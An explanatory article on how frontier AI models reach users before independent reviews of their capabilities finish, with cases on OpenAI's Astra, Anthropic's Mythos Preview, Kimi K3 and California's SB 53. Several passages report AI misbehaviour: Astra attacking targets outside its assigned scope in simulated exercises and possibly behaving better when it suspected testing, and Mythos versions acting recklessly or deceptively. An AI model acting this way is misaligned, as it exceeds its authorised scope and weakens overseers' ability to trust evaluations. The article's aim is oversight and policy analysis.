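# Frontier AI models released before independent review of their disclosed capabilities

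## From trained model to public release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose means that a single model can write text and code, summarise documents and do many other jobs. Companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, usually publish what a new model can do on the day they open it to customers. Some of the abilities they describe, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, could cause serious harm if misused. People outside the company may still be assessing those abilities on that day, or may not have begun.

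*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so a model can drop out of the frontier without changing. The paper uses capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk.

### What a developer has when training ends

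Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of connected units loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm trains the model on very large amounts of data by adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. Engineers do not write capabilities in by hand, and new ones sometimes emerge unpredictably, so developers test a model to find out what it can do. They therefore discover a capability some time after the training that produced it, and the two events have separate dates.

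Training has no single end point. After the initial run, developers do post-training, further rounds that shape the model's behaviour and often raise its performance. A growing share of recent gains has come from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, so a model that looked harmless early on may no longer look harmless a month later.

During training, developers save versions of a model called checkpoints, and the version that outsiders review may not be the one that customers get. A large developer keeps many versions at once, such as research models for its own staff, preview builds for partners and variants with different post-training. Even a single checkpoint can behave differently in two products, because the developer gives it different instructions and filters in each. Filters are one kind of safeguard, a measure that limits misuse or harmful behaviour.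 Other safeguards include refusal training, monitoring and limits on access. Testing a model without its safeguards measures what it can do, while testing it with them measures how much of that an ordinary user can access.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. The non-profit METR introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many of the measures in these frameworks remain voluntary.

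Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which extra duties apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must have safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

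Google DeepMind instead bases its comparable threshold on the additional expected harm that people with low to medium resources could cause with the model's help. The same model could in principle cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

The public learns the results of this testing mainly from the system card, which some developers call a model card. The developer writes this report on the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards, including the parts that summarise other people's tests. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods, and that some cards never name them.

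### Who does the testing

Much of the testing happens inside the companies. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes staff running automated sets of harmful prompts and red-teaming models, which means trying to get round their safeguards through role-play, misleading instructions or persistence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before the decision to release.

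Developers also bring in outside firms. Irregular has evaluated the cyber capabilities of an OpenAI model. Companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs specialise in attacking safeguards. The consulting firm Accenture works with Anthropic as an evaluator through its AI business, Faculty.

Among the non-profits, SecureBio concentrates on biology, and METR and Apollo Research have both run pilot assessments with developers using more than ordinary access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had since begun work with access like that of employees. This is embedded assessment, in which outside reviewers work inside the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware and office space but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information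 or the model's architecture.

The two most important government bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading systems before and after launch. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards.

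Britain can test AI models before release only if the companies consent. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended this arrangement but declined to rule out a law requiring testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Everyone on this list has some form of privileged access, but most outside evaluators work with the same public product as any other user. A university group without privileged access can therefore start its review only after the model is released.

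### Four events and the gap between them

Whether a review comes in time depends on the order of four events: the developer learns of a capability, the developer publicly discloses it, independent reviewers assess it, and the developer gives other people access to the model. A developer cannot disclose a capability it does not know about, but little else about the order is fixed. CAISI's work on unreleased models shows that a review can come before both disclosure and access, since a developer can give reviewers a checkpoint in confidence.

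Access itself comes in stages, and a given model may skip some of them:

- Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company that built it, often before outsiders have access.
- A limited preview gives access to a selected group, such as a few dozen business customers.
- General availability gives access to any ordinary customer, through an app or through a programming interface that lets other software call the model.
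- Open weights means that the developer publishes the model's parameters, after which it cannot withdraw them.

Developers and their critics disagree about which of these steps counts as the release.

The gap is the time during which a model with known significant capabilities is in use before an independent review of those capabilities is finished. A review is independent if the developer neither employs nor controls the reviewers, and they can report unfavourable findings. One workable test of "significant" is whether the model reaches a capability threshold. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability should count as knowing of it for this purpose. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

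In symbols, let K be the day on which the developer knows of the capability, A the day on which access begins at a given stage, and R the day on which the independent review ends. Then

gap = R − max(K, A),

or zero if the result is negative. The later of K and A starts the clock, because a developer sometimes discovers a capability only after release. Each stage of access has its own A and hence its own gap. If no independent review ever takes place there is no R, and the gap stays open for as long as anyone uses the model. The day of disclosure does not appear in the formula at all.

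### Four ways to lack a finished, public review

Sometimes nobody has reviewed a capability before a model's release, even when the developer knows about it. For example, engineers may notice in daily use that a model is very good at breaking into computer systems, and the company may release the model without working out what an attacker could do with it.

More often, only the developer has reviewed the model. The company may have good evidence, but outsiders have only its word for that. The period without independent review still begins on the first day of access, as it does when there is no review at all.

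An independent review may still be under way when access begins. The gap then closes the day the reviewers finish, but only for the capabilities they covered. A narrower review can finish on time but leave other capabilities unassessed. According to NPR, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to review OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, having already reduced the scope of its assessment. One model can be in several of these situations at once, for example if reviewers have assessed its biology capabilities but not its cyber skills.

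In the remaining case, an independent review is finished but unpublished. Someone outside the company has assessed the model, and the people deciding on access can consult the findings when they decide. But customers, legislators and other researchers cannot see what the reviewers found or whether the developer acted on it, so they need the review published rather than more testing done.

Delays like this are fairly common. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduced the institute's first public overview after two years of government testing. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing a scheme with three tiers of access, in which evaluators at the lowest tier need approval before they publish. This requirement is also relevant to whether the review is independent.

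Outsiders cannot tell an unfinished review from a finished one that has not been published. The AI Security Institute posted an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, after OpenAI had released the model. Testing may have ended before the evaluation was posted, so the posting date alone does not show whether the review was finished when the model was released.

### A worked timeline

Suppose a company tests a new checkpoint and finds that it can break into well-defended networks, a capability that meets the company's own cyber threshold. Call that day 0. The reviewers need 28 calendar days, or 20 business days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least that long. All the other numbers are invented.

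| Event | Original plan | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer learns of the capability | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Reviewers receive the checkpoint | Day 10 | Day 2 |
| Internal deployment begins | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| Limited preview begins | Day 24 | Day 24 |
| Developer publishes the system card | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| General availability begins | Day 30 | Day 38 |
| Reviewers finish | Day 38 | Day 30 |
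| Reviewers publish | Day 52 | Day 52 |

Under the original plan, the company knows of the capability for 30 days before disclosing it to the public on the day of general release. Ordinary customers get the model 8 days before the independent review is finished (38 − 30), preview customers 14 days before (38 − 24), and the company's own staff 33 days before (38 − 5). Ordinary customers use the model for 22 days before they can read the reviewers' findings. The review is unfinished for the first 8 of those days, and finished but unpublished for the other 14.

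If two events swap dates, the reviewers finish on day 30 and general availability begins on day 38. To keep their 28 days, the reviewers receive the checkpoint on day 2. For ordinary customers the formula gives 30 − 38, which is negative, so the gap is zero, and the company has eight days to act on the findings before general release. Preview customers still have a gap of 6 days and staff one of 25, because their access began before the review ended. Customers still wait 14 days for the published findings.

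Earlier disclosure alone does not change the gap. If the company keeps to the original plan but publishes its system card on day 15, the public has two weeks' warning of the capability, but the gap for ordinary customers is still 8 days.

The zero in the second plan also depends on customers getting the checkpoint the reviewers saw. If the company keeps training after day 2 and releases a later version on day 38, the review covers a different model from the one customers are using. The gap for the new version stays open until independent reviewers have tested it or established that the old findings still hold.

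## How capabilities come to be disclosed on release day

A developer discloses a capability when it tells anyone outside the company about it, whether a government, a few selected partners or the public. These audiences often learn different things at different times. While testing its Astra model in 2026, for example, OpenAI saw the model use two previously unknown software flaws as steps in an attack. The company began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, and told the public only that the flaws existed. Governments can also learn things that the public does not. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), large developers regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally.

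Disclosures differ in content as well:

- A benchmark score is the model's result on a standard set of tasks.
- A threshold finding is the developer's judgement that a model reaches, or may reach, a level in its safety framework.
- An account of test methods covers such things as how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on.
- A report of failures covers bad behaviour by the model and tests that went wrong.

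Readers can easily misread a score without knowing the methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. But the flaws were already public, and Astra may have learned about them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. On that test, Astra still did much better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

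In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the results were reported without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same kind of result, the outside party supplied those settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did.

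Only one organisation had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several had, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The data came from thirty organisations, so it may omit some outside results. Even so, usually nobody else has published a check of the scores in a launch announcement.

### Why disclosure waits for the release

Capabilities are disclosed on release day partly because the system card is also launch material. When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, it published the card on the same day as *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page for general readers. Both open by announcing, in almost the same words, that the company is releasing the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. Two days before the release, OpenAI had promised more details of its testing in the card "at launch". If the same document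 announces a product and reports its risks, the risk report is due by the launch date.

Parts of the report may need correcting after release. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September. In the first revision, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. In the second, it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which had been wrong since release day because OpenAI had misconfigured the test. Neither change affects the cyber findings, and readers can see what changed in OpenAI's dated log.

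Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so the final results do not exist much earlier. Apollo Research tested what the card calls a near-final version of Astra for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI built several of its own alignment tests only after it finished training the model. It also searched for new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and added protections against the ones that worked. A full report published a month earlier would have described a somewhat different model with weaker safeguards.

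This is a good reason for publishing final scores late, but a weaker one for holding back a threshold finding. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a provisional finding about Astra within a day of the company reaching it and almost four weeks before the release. It gave no scores because staff were still testing. A developer can therefore warn people that a model may be dangerous before it knows exactly how dangerous the model is.

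Commercial secrecy is probably another reason, though the evidence is mostly indirect. A developer that describes a capability early shows its competitors what is possible, and may lead customers to wait for the new model instead of paying for the current one. Companies seldom give this as their reason. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn that competitive pressure could lead developers to put speed before safety. They also found that several companies' frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released.

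OpenAI openly gives security as another reason for secrecy. It withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into, and the methods the model used, because some of those systems may still be unpatched. The card also only summarizes a fuller internal report on OpenAI's safeguards, which contains details that could help attackers. Security can justify withholding such details well after launch, but it does not explain why a developer would wait until release day to publish everything else.

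### What California requires, and when

California law is another cause, because it lets developers publish their transparency reports on the day of release. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Section 22757.12 of SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that this duty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Developers can meet the duty with a system card instead of a separate report.

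Smaller developers must disclose only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The rule on outside evaluators only requires disclosure, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The statute also doesn't require evaluators to be independent, to have a minimum period of access, or to finish before release. A company could give an outside firm two days with the model, publish a short, accurate summary of the firm's involvement, and release the model the same afternoon without breaking this part of the law.

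The legislature chose this approach after passing a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model's risks and implement reasonable safeguards before release, subject to third-party auditing. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations became the basis of SB 53. The Assembly described the new bill as much narrower and "very light-touch".

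Earlier drafts of SB 53 may also have been stricter about timing. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, one version would have required large developers to publish their reports, including the results of third-party evaluations, before deployment. The version that passed lets developers publish on the day of deployment and requires them only to summarise how far third parties were involved.

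Supporters of the law defend it as a way of producing evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain power to check their claims. They also say that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that do such evaluations and assessments. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

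SB 53 can also affect a release more directly, because it requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promises in its framework to commission an independent review before release could therefore face a fine for skipping it. But the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken the promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, as DLA Piper (2025) explains.

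Current frameworks contain few firm promises of this kind. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, though the criteria are demanding for a young industry. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company may behave better than its framework requires, but a regulator can enforce only the text, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

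New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the text with wording close to California's. Like California's law, the amended act allows developers to publish a transparency report at the same time as they release the model.

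New York's and California's laws differ mainly in what they require at times other than release. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Developers must also register with a new office that New York is setting up to oversee them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither state requires a finished independent review before release. In Europe, developers also report to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator there may know more than the public does.

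### Late and missing system cards in 2025

Before SB 53 took effect, US developers had no comparable legal deadline for disclosing capabilities, and several did not disclose them by release day. The table measures the delay from the day the first customers got access.

| Model | First access | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
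| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Deep Research is a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and published its system card when it extended access to other paying customers. The company said it had done its safety testing before the first launch, in which case only the publication of that internal review was late.

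Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", though the label made no difference to what users could do with the model. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety and would publish documentation once the model became generally available. It published the model card two months before general availability, earlier than it had said it would, but three weeks after the public had started using the model.

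OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-4.1, telling TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This is reasonable if stronger models from the same company are already available and their cards cover the same risks. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, for example, were better at reasoning. But the developer decides which models count as frontier, and outsiders need test results to check that decision. California partly avoids this problem because it defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them rather than by the developer's own label.

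Grok 4 had the longest delay, although xAI presented it as the most intelligent model in the world. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing it without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not examine the results until August, so for six weeks they could not tell whether xAI had done the tests.

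A deadline such as SB 53's should make delays like these less common. It could also make same-day disclosure the norm, since a company gains no legal credit for publishing earlier. The four cases show that developers sometimes failed to publish a card by release day in 2025, but not how often, because critics picked these cases out for being late.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute under SB 53 involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI published the system card on time, the same day. It was the first model that OpenAI treated, as a precaution, as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

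The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged a few days later that OpenAI had broken the new law. It argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop a model at this level from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. A large developer can violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own published framework, even if the state never specified the safeguard.

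OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it understood the extra safeguards to be necessary only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. The company did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, but it had no definitive test and relied on indirect measures. It told Fortune it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

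Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law. The attorney general's office said at the time that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. One group alleges a breach and the company denies it, but no breach has been established.

The dispute arose from the kind of loose wording that Stelling and colleagues had criticised. OpenAI had disclosed its interpretation in the system card, and critics based their complaint on that disclosure. But they could start work only after the card was published, when customers already had the model. An independent reviewer with earlier access could have raised the same objection while OpenAI still had time to add the safeguards or clarify the framework.

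### How OpenAI disclosed and released Astra

Astra's release is better documented, and OpenAI disclosed different things about it on different days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability | Nothing yet |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces this conclusion | A provisional threshold finding, without scores |
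| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra Critical | A firm finding, some scores and short accounts of tests |
| 3 September | The rollout begins | The system card, with methods, failures and summaries of outside tests |
| 28 September | The UK's AI Security Institute posts its own evaluation | The institute's findings in its own words |

Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In the August announcement, OpenAI said it was telling the public for the sake of transparency, and promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations on testing. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security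 controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, and now judged them good enough for release. It was still running a new round of attacks on them with its own red-teaming systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced cyber features.

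Readers who wanted to examine the evidence for these judgements had to wait for the card. In one of the main tests, for instance, Astra attacked a widely used browser. OpenAI's post on 1 September described a complete attack in which the model broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. According to the card, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but on a version of the browser that lacked some of its normal defences, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. The second success still supports the Critical finding, and the extra detail better shows how hard the attack was.

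The rollout on 3 September was gradual. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme would get Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "in the coming days".

### Who had tested Astra before 3 September

At least nine outside organisations had tested Astra by the time the rollout began, according to the card. OpenAI names five of them.

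| Tester | Subject | State of the work at release |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Cyberattack skills | Results from three sets of tests |
| SecureBio | Biology | Results, after a shortened review |
| AI Security Institute | Alignment and monitorability | Some tests unfinished, follow-up under way |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Finished after three days |
| Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in content | Results from 1,810 attacks |
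| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

The AI Security Institute had not finished testing Astra's monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It finished four simpler tests but could not complete those in which Astra worked through longer tasks with tools, and it said that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis. In simulated cyber exercises, the institute had also seen Astra attack targets outside its assigned scope, and it was still running experiments to find out whether the model did so only because it recognised the simulation.

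Apollo did finish, but attached a strong warning to its results. It had access to Astra for three days, but had high-volume access with the model's reasoning visible for only two of them. Astra rarely misbehaved, but its reasoning often included remarks that it might be taking a test, and this may have made it behave better than usual. Given this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about whether Astra was aligned.

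Irregular tested the capability that made Astra Critical, its skill at cyberattacks, on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular therefore confirmed that Astra was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

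The Critical level concerns well-protected systems, and the successful attacks on those came from tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 copies of itself to share the work and the targets were different. But the card contains no outside confirmation of the finding that moved Astra from High to Critical. OpenAI had a reason to be cautious, since a company that overstates its model's danger takes on extra safeguards and delay. The larger worry for customers is whether the safeguards work. The outside evidence on that was broader, since the four unnamed firms and SecureBio had all tested them.

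Overall, Astra belongs to the third of the four cases because an independent review was still under way when access began. Several outsiders had tested the model, and the card summarised their results on release day, including some that were unfavourable to OpenAI. The change log records no later addition of the outside findings. The review was incomplete because testing was unfinished, not because the institute's own report came out 25 days after the rollout began.

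The length of the gap is less certain. OpenAI knew of the possible capability on 6 August but first gave organisations access on 3 September, so the gap for those organisations starts on the later date. The gap for the cyber capability is zero if Irregular's work counts as a finished independent review of it. If the review had to cover attacks on fully hardened systems, the gap began on 3 September, and OpenAI's documents give no end date. For the AI Security Institute's unfinished work, 25 days is a reasonable estimate only if the 28 September report marks the end of that work.

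Earlier disclosure did not give reviewers much more time with the model. The public had 27 days' warning that Astra might be Critical, but Apollo had only three days to test it and SecureBio had four. This may be partly because OpenAI was still strengthening the safeguards and had no near-final version to share. It could still have given reviewers an earlier checkpoint in August to measure the raw capability, and let them test the safeguards later.

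## When a model counts as released

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but limited access to about 50 partner organisations, which could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that Anthropic "didn't release" the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a decision to "release the model to a small number of partners".

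The meaning of "released" matters when a rule depends on it. A US executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A preview for 50 partners is arguably not a public release, so a developer could comply with this voluntary arrangement without showing the government the model until months after the first outsiders had it. Laws and bills often use "deploy" instead, and a court could read many of them as covering more than public release.

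The gap formula avoids this dispute by giving each stage of access its own starting date. But it counts a day of use by 50 partners the same as a day of use by millions of customers. To compare the stages properly, we also need to know who is exposed to the model, what the developer can still withdraw, and whether a late review can change anything.

### Internal deployment

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before the company published the system card. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, mainly to check that the model would not damage the company's systems.

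The review did not find everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while Anthropic was monitoring internal use. Anthropic was particularly worried about long tasks with network access, which were hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic considers the final model greatly improved, though not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

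During internal deployment, the company's employees are the people most directly exposed to the model, but a model that can reach the internet may also affect outsiders. The developer still controls every copy, so it can suspend the model, reduce its permissions, retrain it or decide never to sell it. A review that finishes at this stage can therefore change a great deal, although it cannot undo damage the model has already done.

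Anthropic conducted the 24-hour review itself, so the review was not independent. The gap for internal use began on 24 February, unless outside testers had already finished their work by then. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies. These groups tested its cyber capabilities, its potential to help with weapons, and the risks of manipulation and loss of control, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment.

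Apollo Research argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to use their best systems to automate AI research while keeping them away from competitors and outside oversight. The most advanced models may therefore be deployed first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that built them. A rule that requires review before public release would never apply to a model that stays internal.

### Limited preview

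A limited preview may have few users but still affect many people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company extended its preview programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also reports that the first partners had found over 10,000 serious security flaws with the model's help, so restricting access further would have had a drawback.

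A developer may not fully control who gets access, either. According to a Bloomberg story summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the programme. They reportedly kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. If the story is right, a review limited to how vetted partners might use the model would have left out people who had access from the first day.

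The developer can cancel a partner's access, but the partner will still know about the flaws it has found. A review that finishes during the preview can still influence who joins next, what they may do with the model, and whether it becomes generally available. In June, Anthropic said that giving everyone access to Mythos-level cyber capabilities would require safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built.

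Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. According to its system card, the company's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model from general customers. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the restriction could not keep the capability scarce for long. A limited preview therefore gives reviewers only some extra time.

The right moment for review may also differ between capabilities of the same model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because it can find and exploit software flaws without human help. The company judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model. On that judgement, the cyber safeguards were the main obstacle to general availability. An independent reviewer might have disagreed about the biological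 risk, which is a reason to review both capabilities before general availability.

### General availability

Once a model is generally available, the developer no longer chooses its users one by one. Some customers may want to cause harm, and many others may cause it by accident. But the developer normally still runs the model on servers it controls, so it can add filters, close accounts or switch the model off.

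Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as an escalation in the use of export controls. The case matters for the definition of release because it shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its customers within a day.

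A review that finishes after general availability can still lead to new safeguards or a full withdrawal. But withdrawing a model disrupts customers who have built products on it, and developers may hesitate to do so over an uncertain finding. Withdrawal also can't take back what users have already obtained from the model, such as a working attack on somebody's software.

### Open weights and Kimi K3

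The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It offered hosted access the same day and published the weights on 27 July. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses this release to show why a single date cannot describe when a model became available.

For the first eleven days, Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn K3, or kept the weights private if a review had found a serious problem. After it released the weights on 27 July, it could still change its own hosted service, but it could not recall copies that other people had downloaded. Those people could also modify the model's safeguards.

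Suppose independent reviewers needed 28 days, the minimum used in the earlier worked timeline. If they had received K3 on 16 July, when hosted access began, they would have finished on 13 August, 17 days after the weights came out. They would have had to start by 29 June to finish before the weights came out, and by 18 June to finish before hosted access began. The eleven days between hosted access and the release of the weights would have been too short for such a review, though long enough to act on one that was already nearly finished.

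Reviewers who finish after the weights are public can still warn people who use the model, help defenders prepare, or persuade a developer to keep its next model closed, but they cannot reduce the number of copies. They therefore need to finish before publication and to test more than the version with its original safeguards. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in 2025, for instance, it tested versions that had undergone adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training of the kind a malicious user might attempt.

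How many people an open-weight model reaches on its first day depends partly on the hardware it needs. Moonshot advises running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, so most individuals and small organisations cannot run it unless they use someone else's equipment. The smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary computer may have.

### Recording four dates

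Commey proposes that release records give four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and its actual use by each kind of group, such as small hospitals, security teams or criminal organisations. The record should be updated whenever a change, such as a fall in the cost of running the model, brings the model within reach of another group.

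The dates can be far apart or identical. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss all had open weights on the day of announcement. The record for the two main cases in this section looks like this:

| Event | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 7 April 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
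| Hosted access | About 50 partners in April; about 150 more invited on 2 June | 16 July |
| Weights | Not published | 27 July |
| Actual use | Anthropic's staff from 24 February; partners from April; reportedly some unauthorised users from 7 April | Depends on the user's hardware and skills |

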